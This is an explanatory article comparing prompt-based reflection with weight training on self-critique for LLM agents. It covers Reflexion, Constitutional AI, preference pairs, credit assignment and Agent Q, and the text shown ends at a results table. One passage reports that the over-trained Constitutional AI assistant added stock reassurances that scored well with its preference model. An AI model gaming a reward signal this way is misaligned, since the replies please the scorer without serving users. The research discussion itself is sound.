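# Training an LLM Agent on Its Own Self-Critique, Compared with Adapting It Through Prompts

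## Agents, self-critique and the two places a lesson can be kept

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that continues text. An LLM agent is an LLM working in a loop with an environment. It chooses an action, such as a database query or a click on a web page, reads the result, and chooses the next action. When an agent fails at a task, its model can often write a usable account of the failure that names the wrong action and proposes a better one. Researchers call this account a self-critique or a reflection. A developer can add it to the prompt for the next attempt, which leaves the model unchanged, or turn it into training data and change the model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine its output. Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) note in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* that research on the two practices has developed mostly separately, which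 makes their reported gains hard to compare.

### The agent loop

Suppose a traveller asks an airline's customer-service agent to cancel a flight. The agent has one tool that looks up bookings, another that cancels them, and a rulebook stating which tickets passengers may cancel. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of this kind, in which a second language model plays the customer and the agent can reach the database only through its tools. The tools enforce some of the rules. For example, they return an error if a payment method is missing from the customer's profile. But the cancellation tool will cancel any booking it receives, so the agent must look up the booking first and apply the cancellation rules itself. If it cancels first, the tool reports success and the conversation may not reveal the mistake.

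The benchmark detects the mistake at the end by comparing the final database with the one a correct attempt would have produced. This is an outcome check, a test of success that does not depend on the opinion of the agent or any critic. But Yao and colleagues point out that an agent could break the rules by filing a return without asking the customer to confirm, and still leave the database in the right state.

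The history at any step is everything the agent has read and done so far. An action is what it produces next, such as a tool call or a message to the customer. *ReAct* (2022) extended actions to include written reasoning, so "I need the fare class first" is also an action, although it doesn't change the database. The trajectory is the full record of one attempt. Gao, Geng and colleagues write it in *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) as $\tau = (o_0, a_0, o_1, a_1, \ldots)$, where $o$ is what the agent observes and $a$ is what it does. In the airline case, $o_0$ is the traveller's request, $a_0$ is the lookup, $o_1$ is the booking record, and $a_1$ is the cancellation or the refusal.

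The policy is the model seen as a probability distribution over next actions:

$$\pi_\theta(a \mid c) = \prod_{k} \pi_\theta(y_k \mid c,\, y_{<k})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights and $c$ for the context, which is all the text the model reads before it acts (instructions, tool descriptions, stored notes and the history). The formula contains a product because a language model writes an action $a$ one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and $y_1, y_2, \ldots$ are those tokens.

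Experience can alter an agent's behaviour by changing either its context $c$ or its weights $\theta$. Suppose that when a customer asks to cancel, the airline agent looks up the booking first with probability 0.3. A developer adds the line "check the fare class before cancelling" to the prompt, and the probability rises to 0.9. This changes the context from $c$ to $c'$ but leaves $\theta$ the same, so deleting the line returns the probability to 0.3. Alternatively, the developer could train the model until it looks up the booking with probability 0.9 on the original prompt. The change is then in $\theta$, and there is no line to delete. The notation in the literature can be confusing here, because Gao and colleagues use $\theta$ for the model and its context together, while Mirtaheri and colleagues use it only for the weights.

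Changing the weights need not mean changing all of them. Many of the experiments on agents use LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, a method that Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, devised to make training cheaper. A model's weights sit in large matrices. LoRA freezes each chosen matrix $W_0$ and trains two thin matrices beside it, so that the model computes with

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

where $B$ has $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows, and $r$ is small. For a square matrix with 12,288 rows, the size found in GPT-3, full training adjusts about 151 million numbers; with $r = 4$, LoRA adjusts about 98,000. $B$ starts at zero, so the adapter has no effect until training begins. For GPT-3, Hu and colleagues cut the file that stores one trained variant from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes, though running it still requires the original model. Subtracting $BA$ restores that original exactly. A lesson in a LoRA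 adapter is thus a lesson in the weights, even though an engineer can detach it as a separate file.

### Reflexion: the lesson as text

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known form of the context route. An Actor attempts the task and produces a trajectory. An Evaluator returns a verdict, often just pass or fail. A third component reads the trajectory, the verdict and any earlier reflections, then writes down what went wrong and what to do instead. The program stores this text in a memory, resets the environment, and starts the Actor again with the memory in its prompt. This repeats until the Evaluator accepts an attempt or the trials run out. Context windows were short in 2023, so the memory held only the last one to three reflections.

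The Actor and the component that writes the reflections are language models. The Evaluator can be a language model too, or just a few lines of code. In ALFWorld, a set of household tasks played in text, one version of the Evaluator stopped the agent when it repeated an action with the same result more than three times or took more than 30 actions. With this simple rule, the agent completed 130 of 134 tasks over repeated trials.

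One of those tasks was to examine a mug under a desk lamp. The agent saw a mug and a lamp on desk 1, took the mug to desk 2, which had no lamp, and tried twice to switch one on. In its reflection, it advised itself to look for the lamp before the mug and noted that the lamp was on desk 1. On the second attempt it went to desk 1, again took the mug first, then switched on the lamp and succeeded. It did not follow the advice about order, which was its diagnosis of the failure, and knowing the lamp's location was enough. A partly wrong critique like this may do no harm in a prompt, because the model can act on one sentence and ignore the next. Training that treated the diagnosis as correct might have reinforced the wrong part.

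Reflexion's most quoted result is on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, where it solved 91% and GPT-4 alone solved 80%. These figures are now of historical interest, but an experiment testing the method's components remains useful. For each problem, the model wrote a handful of unit tests, ran its program against them, and reflected on the failures. Shinn and colleagues removed the tests and the written reflection one at a time on 50 hard Rust problems. GPT-4 alone solved 60% and the full method 68%. Without the written reflection, the score was 60%, the same as GPT-4 alone. Without the tests, it fell to 52%, because the agent could not tell whether its program was already correct and kept making harmful edits. Each eight-point difference is only four problems, so the effect sizes are rough. Reflexion also did poorly where its tests were less reliable. On MBPP, a second Python benchmark,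 the model's own tests passed wrong programs far more often (16% of the time, against about 1% on HumanEval), and Reflexion scored slightly below GPT-4 alone. On WebShop, a simulated online store, the reflections were unhelpful, and the researchers stopped after four trials without progress.

This procedure never changes the model's weights. Xu, Dai and Zhang (2026), in *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory*, write this as $\theta_t = \theta_0$. An agent with thousands of stored critiques still starts every session with the model it had on the first day. They accept that the system as a whole may perform much better, but the improvement lasts only while the agent can read the stored text.

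In *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), one model drafts an answer, criticises it and rewrites it up to four times, all within a single task. This worked well for style but hardly at all for mathematics, where ChatGPT approved its own reasoning on 94% of problems. Current systems have moved towards memories that outlast any one task. In ACE (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025, *Agentic Context Engineering*), a Generator attempts tasks, a Reflector draws lessons from the attempts, and a Curator adds the lessons to a growing playbook as separate entries.

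Keeping separate entries is meant to stop the memory from collapsing. When Zhang and colleagues had a model rewrite its whole memory after each task, the memory shrank in a single step from 18,282 tokens to 122, and accuracy dropped from 66.7% to 57.1%, below the 63.7% that the agent reached with no memory. Adding entries one by one avoids the collapse but can make the prompt too long. Their design includes a step that removes duplicates, but *Counterfactual Distillation* (2026) reports that the public code only appends entries without effective pruning. That paper caps the playbook at 100 entries in its own experiments to keep the prompt manageable.

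### Constitutional AI: the lesson as training data

Training a model's weights on its own criticism predates Reflexion. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, used a model's criticism of its own answers to train a chatbot to be less harmful. The work dealt only with single replies, not sequences of actions in an environment.

In the first stage, the researchers gave a helpful but unguarded assistant prompts designed to draw out harmful replies. When asked for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi, it recommended an app. The researchers then used a fixed instruction to ask what was harmful in this reply, and the assistant wrote that the act would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. When instructed to rewrite its reply, it advised against the idea. The researchers ran four such rounds on each of 182,831 prompts, each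 time using a principle drawn at random from a written set of 16, the "constitution" of the title. They then trained a model on the original prompts paired with revised replies, leaving out the first replies and the critiques, so that it learned to give the improved answers without a critique in its context.

In the second stage, the model from the first stage wrote two replies to each prompt, and a feedback model judged which was less harmful according to one of the principles. The researchers trained a preference model on these judgements to score replies, then used reinforcement learning to push the assistant towards high-scoring ones. Crowdworkers judged the final assistant less harmful than assistants trained on human labels for harm.

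This procedure is only loosely self-critique. The helpful assistant wrote the critiques, but the researchers started training from a pretrained model that had not yet been made into an assistant. The second stage used another separate model for feedback, and people still supplied the helpfulness labels. When Bai and colleagues read samples of the critiques, they found many of them inaccurate or overstated, although the revisions were generally better than the first replies. With large models, asking directly for a revision without a critique worked almost as well, so the written critique may have contributed less than the instruction to rewrite.

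Nothing outside the models checked the harmlessness labels during training. Too much training made the assistant overly harsh, or led it to add stock reassurances to its replies, telling users that they were "valid, valued, and cared for". These phrases presumably scored well with the preference model, and the training had no other measure of harm to correct them.

### From single replies to sequences of actions

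Constitutional AI could replace a bad reply outright because the question before it stayed the same. An agent's trajectory cannot be corrected this way, because later steps depend on earlier ones. Suppose the airline agent cancels a ticket that the rules protect, apologises when the traveller complains, offers a voucher and closes the conversation. The whole attempt is marked as a failure at the end, although most of its actions were reasonable. The critic has to work out which action caused the failure, a problem known in reinforcement learning as credit assignment. If it correctly proposes a lookup instead of the cancellation, the rest of the record is no longer useful, because the traveller was complaining about a cancellation that the corrected version does not contain. Only running the lookup would show what happens next, and outside a simulator it may be impossible to undo the cancellation.

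In return, an environment can offer what Constitutional AI lacked, a check on the result. Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Reflex*, rely on such a check to build their training data. For each failed trajectory an analysing model, working with an automatic verifier, marks the first faulty turn, $t^*$. The program restores the environment to a snapshot taken just before that turn, appends a short written piece of corrective advice, $\kappa$, to the history $h_{t^*}$, and lets the agent continue:

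$$y \sim \pi_0(\cdot \mid h_{t^*} \oplus \kappa)$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the agent before training, $\oplus$ means "followed by", and $y$ is the new continuation. If the verifier finds that the task now succeeds, the program stores the pair $(h_{t^*}, y)$ and discards the advice, so the training example contains the better behaviour but not the text that produced it, as in Constitutional AI. The advice is not pure self-critique, since the analysing model derives it by comparing successes and failures from nine different models. Other methods also keep the faulty action, using it as the rejected response in a pair with the correction as the chosen response.

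Dong and colleagues object that in Reflexion and Self-Refine, the critique comes from the same policy that failed, so a tool result that is well-formed but wrong is seldom contradicted. The objection is sound, but it concerns the source of the critique and the lack of a check on it. It applies equally to training on the same unverified text, because moving a lesson from the prompt to the weights doesn't make it true.

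Moving a lesson between the context and the weights does change other things. According to Mirtaheri and colleagues, text in the context is available on the next task and leaves the weights intact, but it shares limited space with every other lesson and adds to the cost of each call. A change to the weights persists and takes up no space in the prompt, but it is expensive to make, and an update that helps with one task can hurt another. Nobody can inspect a lesson in a LoRA adapter by reading it, as anyone can with a line in a playbook.

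It is harder to settle how broadly a trained lesson applies. Xu and colleagues compare stored reflections to a diary, which helps only a person who consults it, and trained weights to a lesson the person has absorbed and carries everywhere. The analogy assumes that training produces something general, but it may instead produce a habit tied to the examples. Xu and colleagues also acknowledge that a frozen model that reads a well-stated rule can sometimes apply it to cases the rule's author never saw. Suppose one copy of an agent reads the critique "look up the booking before cancelling it" at the start of every attempt, while another copy of the same model is trained on it once and never sees it again. How would the two behave differently?

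## Turning a critique into a chosen and a rejected action

To train an agent on a critique, a developer has to turn it into training data, usually a preference pair. Each pair contains one history and two possible next actions, one marked chosen and the other rejected. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) then adjusts the weights to make the chosen action more probable relative to the rejected one, measuring the change against a frozen copy of the model. DPO takes the labels as given, so a wrong label trains the agent towards the mistake.

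### What a critique supplies

Suppose the airline agent cancels a protected ticket and then writes: "The attempt failed. The mistake was the cancellation. I did not know what kind of ticket it was. I should have looked up the booking first." These sentences give, in order, a verdict, the step at fault, a diagnosis and a replacement action. Many critiques contain only some of these.

A preference pair needs two parts of the critique, the step and the replacement. The step determines the history and supplies the rejected action, and the replacement becomes the chosen action. The verdict only picks out the attempts worth correcting, and the diagnosis doesn't appear in the pair. The diagnosis may help the agent find a better action, but a pair can be sound even if the diagnosis is wrong, as long as the step and the replacement are right.

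An outcome check can easily show whether an attempt succeeded but, as *ReGRPO* (2026) points out, it doesn't identify the faulty step or provide a correction. Finding the step may be harder than fixing it. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026) cites a 2024 paper by Tyen and colleagues titled "LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them given the error location". That paper tested older models, but the methods for building pairs of chosen and rejected actions still differ mainly in how they find the faulty step.

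Some methods also train the agent on the diagnosis. In *ReGRPO*, the agent learns to write a structured reflection on its failed step, followed by the corrected action. If a diagnosis in the training data is wrong, the agent can learn to write that too.

### One pair from start to finish

Suppose the airline's rules forbid cancelling its cheapest fare more than 24 hours after purchase. A traveller who bought that fare a week earlier asks to cancel the flight ($o_0$). The agent asks for the booking reference ($a_0$), and the traveller gives it ($o_1$). The agent cancels the booking ($a_1$), the tool returns a success message ($o_2$), and the agent promises a refund ($a_2$). Because the rules forbade this cancellation, the final database is wrong and the attempt fails the outcome check.

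The critic first has to find the faulty step, which is $a_1$, taken after the history $h_1 = (o_0, a_0, o_1)$. The promised refund is the most visible mistake, but withdrawing it would leave the booking cancelled.

The program then restores the situation before $a_1$ by cutting the text back to $h_1$ and resetting the database. Without the database reset, the lookup would return a cancelled booking, and the rerun would test a situation that never arose. Restoration can also fail in less obvious ways. Xue, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *EvoCUA*, train an agent that operates a desktop computer, where network delays and small rendering differences can make the same actions lead to different screens. When they return to an earlier point to collect corrections, they keep only the cases in which the restored environment matches the original record.

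The next step is to get the better action. A developer could copy the one named in the critique directly into the pair. Alternatively, the program can append the critique to the prompt and let the agent choose again, as Dong and colleagues do. The agent then writes the new action in its own format, with the right booking reference filled in.

The program carries out the lookup, which shows the fare and the purchase date. It then deletes the critique from the prompt and lets the agent continue. Otherwise the agent might succeed by using the critique again at a later step, and the trained agent will not have it. If the agent explains the rule, declines to cancel and leaves the database correct, changing one action has turned a failure into a success.

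This test discards some good corrections and accepts some bad ones. If the agent looks up the booking, reads the fare and cancels anyway, the attempt fails even though the lookup was right. If the critic had instead proposed refusing the request outright, the database would again end up correct, because the agent must not cancel this particular ticket. Training on that pair would teach the agent to refuse without checking the booking, and the error would show only on tasks where the rules allow the cancellation.

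A single rerun can also succeed by luck, since the agent samples its actions and the simulated customer varies its replies. A more careful test is to continue several times from each action and compare the success rates. If 7 of 10 continuations succeed after the lookup and none after the cancellation, the difference is clear, but if the counts are 5 and 4, the two actions may be equally good. *The Trace Is the State* (2026) applies this idea to teams of LLM agents, valuing a message by replacing it with alternatives and continuing from the same point. *Same Luck, Different Choice* (2026) reduces the noise by using the same chance events in the real and hypothetical runs, which requires tools that are deterministic or have cached results.

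Finally, the program stores the pair without the critique:

$$(h_1,\; a^+,\; a^-) = (\text{request and reference},\; \text{look up the booking},\; \text{cancel the booking})$$

If the agent writes out its reasoning before acting, the developer should check that text too, because a chosen action that begins "as the advice suggests" would train the agent to mention advice it no longer has. The pair excludes everything after $a_1$, including the promised refund and the correct refusal.

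### What a bad pair teaches

Training on a pair can reinforce any difference between its two actions, whether or not that difference was the mistake. The two actions in a valid pair must therefore follow the same history, represent different decisions, and be well-formed in the same format. In *Agentic-DPO*, Chen and Yuille (2026) apply these conditions by sampling four actions from the agent in training at each step of an expert's run. They discard any that the program cannot parse and any that amount to the expert's own decision, such as the same tool call with its arguments in another order. From the remaining actions, they choose the one to which the agent assigns the highest probability as the rejected action. If none remains, they skip the step.

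If the chosen and rejected actions come from different histories, a good action can end up rejected. Suppose the history stored with the pair shows that the agent looked up the booking and found a refundable ticket, but the rejected cancellation comes from another conversation, in which the agent had checked nothing. Training on this pair then discourages the agent from cancelling when cancelling would be correct.

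The stored prompt also has to match the prompt the agent will see in use. If the critique is left in, the agent would learn to act well when someone has just told it what to do. Removing too much text is also harmful. In *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning*, Tang (2026) gives a customer-service agent a planning prompt that includes a rule to look up a reservation before cancelling it. An early version of the system trained on pairs without the planning prompt but used the prompt in operation, and its average reward fell from 0.349 to 0.296. Tang's later pairs include the prompt.

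If the two actions express the same decision in different words, training teaches the agent a preference about style. Cases where the decisions differ but are both right are harder to detect. Chen and Yuille assume that any departure from the expert is a mistake and do not run the agent's alternative to check. Training could therefore penalise an agent for a harmless choice, such as confirming the traveller's name before looking up the booking.

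If the rejected action is a broken tool call, the agent can also learn to prefer valid syntax without learning anything about cancellations. Chen and Yuille use the same format for both actions in a pair, and render each pair in several formats and with altered histories. They tested a 2-billion-parameter model on StableToolBench, a tool-use benchmark. Without this variation, accuracy slipped from 90.9% to 88.0% on the standard tasks, but fell from 85.5% to 76.6% on tasks with changes such as renamed tools. When they skipped the initial training on expert examples, accuracy was zero because the program could not parse any of the agent's output.

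### Why whole-trajectory pairs punish good steps

Comparing complete attempts removes the need to find the faulty step. *Trial and Error* (Song, Yin and colleagues, 2024) does this without any critique, using a method called ETO that many later papers use as a baseline. The agent first learns to imitate expert runs, then attempts each training task once. If its attempt earns a different reward from the expert's, the two complete runs form a pair, with the higher-scoring run as the chosen one.

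The probability of a run is the product of the probabilities of its actions, so its logarithm is a sum. Apart from a scaling factor, the quantity that DPO tries to increase is

$$\sum_{j}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a^w_j\mid h^w_j)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a^w_j\mid h^w_j)}\;-\;\sum_{j}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a^l_j\mid h^l_j)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a^l_j\mid h^l_j)}$$

where $w$ marks the winning run, $l$ the losing run, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the frozen copy. Every action in the losing run enters the second sum with the same weight. If the agent cancels the ticket and then apologises politely, training pushes down both the cancellation and the apology.

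Steps that the two runs share cancel out only if both the history and the action are identical. If the expert words the opening question differently, the method treats the agent's equally good question as a rejected action, and no later steps cancel out because their histories differ too. Song and colleagues list as a limitation that the method treats the agent as wrong from its first action, although the real mistake may come later.

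*TAPO* (2026) gives a formal definition of the same fault in reinforcement learning, where one score covers a whole attempt. Let $p^+$ be the probability that an attempt containing a particular tool call succeeds, and let $\hat{A}$ be the credit an attempt receives. The value of the call is

$$Q = p^+\,\mathbb{E}[\hat{A}\mid \text{success}] + (1-p^+)\,\mathbb{E}[\hat{A}\mid \text{failure}]$$

A failed attempt supplies only the second term. Credit is misassigned when a useful call with $p^+ > 0$ receives the same penalty as a useless call with $p^+ \approx 0$. If the agent also trains on its own successes, useful calls can regain credit from them. In ETO, the winning run usually comes from the expert, so the agent's own good steps have less chance to regain credit.

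Even so, ETO improved the agents that Song and colleagues tested. On the simulated store WebShop, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model's average score rose from 63.1 after imitation to 67.4 after ETO. On unfamiliar tasks in ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments, its score rose from 53.0 to 65.0. These results depended heavily on expert runs. When the researchers skipped the imitation stage and trained the model only on pairs of its own attempts, its WebShop score fell from 17.9 to 12.5. Training it first on its own successful attempts and then on pairs raised the score to 51.2.

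Song and colleagues also tried pairs of single actions. The agent followed the expert's run up to some step and then chose its own action, which they judged by the final reward. With the same training settings, the WebShop score fell to 8.3. A learning rate ten times smaller and a stronger constraint to stay close to the frozen copy brought it to 62.8, about where it had been before the preference training. They suspect that the final reward was a poor measure of the individual action. Smaller pairs need more accurate labels because the whole effect of a wrong label falls on one decision.

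### Finding the step by comparing attempts

If an agent sometimes succeeds at a task, a program can compare a failed attempt with a successful one. Tang does this with a 9-billion-parameter model on tau2-bench, a successor to τ-bench. The program first searches the successful attempts for a moment that resembles the failure. Both moments must involve the same entity, such as a booking, and the same pending goal. At least 40% of the fields known in either attempt must be known in both. If the agent acted differently at that moment, the successful attempt supplies the history and chosen action, and the failed attempt supplies the rejected action.

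If no such moment exists, the program compares the two attempts message by message, using the speaker and the first 50 characters of each message, and takes the next action from each attempt after the first difference. The histories before these two actions are more alike than with matching by state, which can put a rejected action into a conversation where the agent knew quite different facts.

But the first difference between two attempts may not be a mistake. The benchmark annotates correct actions, and Tang uses these annotations to discard a pair if the successful attempt had already gone wrong or the supposedly bad action was correct. This removed 57% of the candidate pairs in retail, 26% in airline, 14% in telecom and 12% in banking. The program also drops near-identical actions and keeps at most five pairs per task, which left 161 pairs in all. Most real environments have no such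 annotations, so a simple comparison there could produce many faulty pairs, judging by the retail figure.

Comparing attempts doesn't help on a task the agent never solves, and it helps little when the agent fails because it never acts. In about half of the telecom attempts, the agent used up its 50 steps on lookups, so there was no wrong final action to replace.

*TGPO* (2025) arranges a web agent's attempts as a tree, where several actions can branch from the same state. When two of these actions are paired, the one whose branch has the higher total reward is the chosen action and the other is the rejected one. Pairs with a larger difference in reward carry more weight in training.

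Xue and colleagues also compare failed and successful runs, but they build two kinds of pair from each mistake. They look for the first step $t^*$ where the failed run departs from a successful reference run while the two environments are still equivalent. One kind of pair teaches the agent to avoid the error at that step. The rejected action is the agent's wrong action at $t^*$, and the chosen action, with its reasoning, comes from the reference run or from a general model that looks at the screen.

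The other pair starts at $t^*+1$, just after the error. In the rejected response, the agent carries on as if nothing were wrong. In the chosen response, it stops, describes the unexpected screen and plans a remedy. For the airline agent, the history would now include the wrongful cancellation. The agent would promise a refund in the rejected response, while in the chosen one it would notice that nobody had checked the fare and try to have the booking restored. Here the diagnosis is part of the chosen response because the agent needs to learn to produce it.

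Pairs that teach recovery fill a gap left by pairs that only correct actions, because an agent trained solely on histories without mistakes has no examples of how to recover from one. In EvoCUA, preference training added 3.21 percentage points for a 32-billion-parameter model and 3.02 for a 72-billion-parameter one on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks. The training used both kinds of pair, so these gains do not show how much the recovery pairs contributed.

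### Changing one action and running on

Comparing two existing attempts cannot show that a particular action caused the failure, because later actions usually differ too. In *Verified Critical Step Optimization for LLM Agents*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026) change one action and then run the rest of the attempt from there. Their method, CSO, starts from failed attempts by an 8-billion-parameter agent that searches the web and handles files. At each step, a stronger model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, proposes five alternative actions and scores them and the original from 0 to 1 against a written rubric. A step becomes a candidate for this test if the original scores below 0.45 and at least one alternative scores above 0.65.

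The program then puts the alternative into the run and lets the smaller agent finish the task by itself. If the final answer is right, the alternative becomes the chosen action and the original becomes the rejected one. The smaller agent finishes the task because a good alternative is of little use if only Claude can continue from it.

Li and colleagues compared CSO with other ways of training the same agent. They used 103 text questions from GAIA, a test that requires multi-step research, and 100 search tasks from XBench-DeepSearch.

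| Training after imitation | GAIA (%) | XBench |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 35.9 | 23 |
| Whole-run pairs (ETO) | 38.9 | 22 |
| Pairs at every step, scored by Claude (Step-DPO) | 38.9 | 25 |
| Steps from successful runs against steps from failed runs (IPR) | 44.6 | 24 |
| Pairs that changed the outcome (CSO) | 49.5 | 29 |

The ranking fits the argument about blame, but the tests are small. Each GAIA question counts for about one percentage point, so CSO's lead over IPR is five questions, averaged over three runs. A language model also judged whether each answer matched the reference. Building the CSO data used about 19% more tokens than building the Step-DPO data, not counting the initial attempts that both methods need. ETO used 50% more, because it also needs complete expert runs.

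With repeated rounds of training, ETO eventually fell below the imitation-trained agent on the easiest GAIA questions, while CSO kept its gain. Li and colleagues attribute ETO's decline to penalizing good steps. Song and colleagues had also seen ETO decline over several rounds, but attributed it to overfitting on a fixed set of expert runs. Both explanations are plausible, and neither paper separates the two effects.

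Chen and Yuille provide further evidence against whole-run pairs. On τ-bench's retail tasks, a 9-billion-parameter model succeeded 21.7% of the time after imitation, 20.9% after ETO and 41.4% after Agentic-DPO. The ETO results varied widely between training runs (standard deviation 11.8 points). Agentic-DPO also varies the format of its examples, but imitation with the same varied formats reached only 23.8%, so most of the gain must have come from other parts of the method.

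### Near-misses as rejected examples

The choice of rejected example also matters, because an agent learns little from a comparison with an attempt so poor that it would never repeat it. *Co-Evolving Agents* (Jung, Padhi and colleagues, 2025) trains a second "failure agent" on pairs of failed attempts in which one earned a higher reward than the other. The failure agent learns to produce near-misses, which serve as rejected examples for the main agent.

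One WebShop task is to buy a machine-washable curtain of a given size for under $60. An agent trained with ETO clicked an early search result, chose the size and bought the curtain without checking whether it was washable, scoring 0.50. The failure agent compared several products, checked the washing instructions and price, and picked the right size. Its purchase still failed, but it scored 0.75. In ScienceWorld, the ETO agent tried to grow a lemon by planting seeds in pots of water and then mostly waiting. The failure agent prepared soil, planted the seeds and managed pollination, but failed at the last action.

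These pairs still compare whole runs, so rejecting a near-miss also rejects its many good steps. But a near-miss resembles a successful run more closely than a worse failure does, and more of the difference between the two runs may lie in the decision that failed. Some of the main agent's pairs prefer a better failure to a worse one. Because Jung and colleagues add a small imitation term for the preferred run, the main agent partly imitates failed attempts. The method also depends on graded rewards, because a database check that returns only right or wrong cannot rank two failures.

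Across three benchmarks, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model averaged 64.1 with this method and 58.3 with ETO. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model averaged 66.3 and 59.5, respectively. When the researchers replaced the failure agent with a second agent trained to succeed, the Llama model scored 62.8 on WebShop, compared with 66.7 using the full method, so the extra model alone does not explain the gain.

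The size of the improvement is less certain, because ETO scored lower in Jung and colleagues' experiments than in its original paper. Song and colleagues had reported 67.4 for ETO on WebShop with the same base model, and 65.0 on unfamiliar ScienceWorld tasks. Jung and colleagues got 63.0 and 55.5 from ETO, and 66.7 and 62.0 from their own method. The WebShop training sets differed in size, which may explain part of the difference between the ETO scores.

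### Whether words or outcomes decide the label

*From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, counts 56 core methods. According to the survey, using a language model as a critic has no direct counterpart in earlier reinforcement learning. But a method can involve a critic, or use the word "reflection", without using the critic to decide which action is better.

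*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a case where the critic does decide which action is chosen and which is rejected. A checker passes or fails each action of a web agent and gives a reason, for instance that the agent set a task's priority to Low when the goal specified High. Each pair consists of a passing action (chosen) and a failing action (rejected) from different attempts that reached the same page with the same goal. A good action keeps its pass even if the attempt later fails, and no attempt has to be rerun. However, if the checker fails an unusual but valid action, the attempt's final outcome does not correct the error.

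| Source | Where the chosen action comes from | What decides the label |
|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | Usually an expert's run | Outcome |
| Jung and colleagues | An expert's run or a better failure | Graded outcome |
| Tang | The agent's own successful run | Outcome, with annotations of correct actions |
| Xue and colleagues | A successful run or text from another model | Both: outcomes sort the runs, and models help write the corrections |
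| Li and colleagues | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Both: Claude selects candidates, and the outcome decides |
| Chen and Yuille | An expert's run | Agreement with the expert |
| Verma | An action that passed the checker | The checker's verdict |

Tang calls the pair-building stage "structured reflection", but the labels come from task results and the benchmark's annotations. The stage's success is therefore evidence about learning from outcomes, and provides little evidence about whether a model's written judgement of its own work is reliable.

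Li and colleagues tested how much each source contributed. When Claude's scores alone decided the labels, there were 4,126 pairs and the trained agent reached 43.6% on GAIA. Adding the outcome check cut the number of pairs to 671 and raised the result to 49.5%. The outcome check without Claude's scores gave 1,967 pairs and a result of 48.5%, one question fewer than with both. The scores thus mainly reduced the number of pairs, while the check improved their quality. Training on the scores alone still beat the agent's initial 35.9%, so unchecked judgements from a stronger model were of some use.

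Another experiment replaced Claude's alternative actions with successful ones from the agent itself. The agent reached 42.7%, about half the gain of the full method. This is the closest any of these experiments comes to self-critique, but Claude still helped locate the critical steps, which an agent working alone would have to find itself.

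## Two systems in full: a web-booking agent and a radio-network controller

The Agent Q and ReDSI papers both describe their systems as improving through self-critique or reflection. Agent Q, a web agent from 2024, used a copy of its own base model as the critic and also tried out the actions. ReDSI, a 2026 controller for mobile networks, instead gets its critique from a different, much larger model and trains on the suggestions without trying them first.

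### Agent Q: ranking actions and trying them

In *Agent Q*, Putta, Mills and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, to book restaurant tables on OpenTable. Each request gives a restaurant, a date, a time and a party size. The agent first writes a plan. At each later step, it writes a thought, issues a browser command such as a click, and explains what it did. Because web pages are long, its history contains all the past actions but only the current page.

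On each page the agent proposes $K$ actions, and the critic ranks them by how much they would help with the request. It picks the best action, then the best of those remaining, until all $K$ are in order. The critic is the same base model, with its weights frozen while the agent learns. Putta and colleagues call this ranking self-critique, although the critic compares possible next actions rather than diagnosing a failed attempt, as Reflexion does.

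The agent then tries some of the actions in the browser. To decide which, the program uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method that treats each page as a branching point and gives more attempts to the branches that look promising. From history $h$ it picks the action $a$ with the highest value of

$$Q_{\text{search}}(h,a) + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\log N(h)}{1+N(h,a)}}$$

Here $Q_{\text{search}}$ is the action's success rate so far, $N(h)$ counts the visits to this point, and $N(h,a)$ counts how often the agent took the action from there. The second term is large for actions that the agent has rarely tried, and the constant $c$ controls how much this matters. The agent carries out the action and continues until the attempt ends. The result $R$ is 1 for a correct booking and 0 otherwise, and the program averages it into the value of every action along the way:

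$$Q_{\text{search}} \leftarrow \frac{N\,Q_{\text{search}} + R}{N+1}$$

An action that led to a booking in three attempts out of five has a search value of 0.6. If the agent has tried an action only once, its value can only be 0 or 1, which says little about how good the action is. Putta and colleagues therefore combine the search value with a score based on the critic's ranking:

$$Q = \alpha\,Q_{\text{search}} + (1-\alpha)\,Q_{\text{critic}}$$

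Two actions from the same history become a preference pair if their combined values differ by at least a set threshold. The action with the higher value is the preferred one.

Suppose a user wants a table for four at 7 p.m., and the restaurant's page is set to a party of two. The agent proposes three actions. With $\alpha = 0.5$, and with invented values for the search and the critic, the calculation looks like this:

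| Proposed action | Search | Critic | Combined |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Change the party size to four | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.80 |
| Click the 7 p.m. slot | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| Go back to the search results | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 |

If the threshold is 0.4, changing the party size forms a pair with each of the other two actions. Those two differ from each other by only 0.35, so the program discards that comparison.

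The critic has the most influence on tasks that the agent never completes, because all the search values are then zero. In this example, changing the party size would still score 0.5 higher than going back, which is enough to form a pair, and the critic alone would decide the label. CSO would produce no pair here because it requires the alternative to turn the failure into a success. Agent Q can learn from harder tasks as a result, but on those tasks nothing corrects the critic's mistakes.

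### What the critic added on OpenTable

Putta and colleagues first trained the model to imitate its own successful attempts. All the later versions started from the resulting model.

| Version | Success on OpenTable (%) |
|---|---:|
| Llama 3 70B before training | 18.6 |
| Trained on successful attempts | 67.2 |
| Then on pairs of whole attempts | 71.8 |
| Or on pairs of actions, using search values alone | 75.2 |
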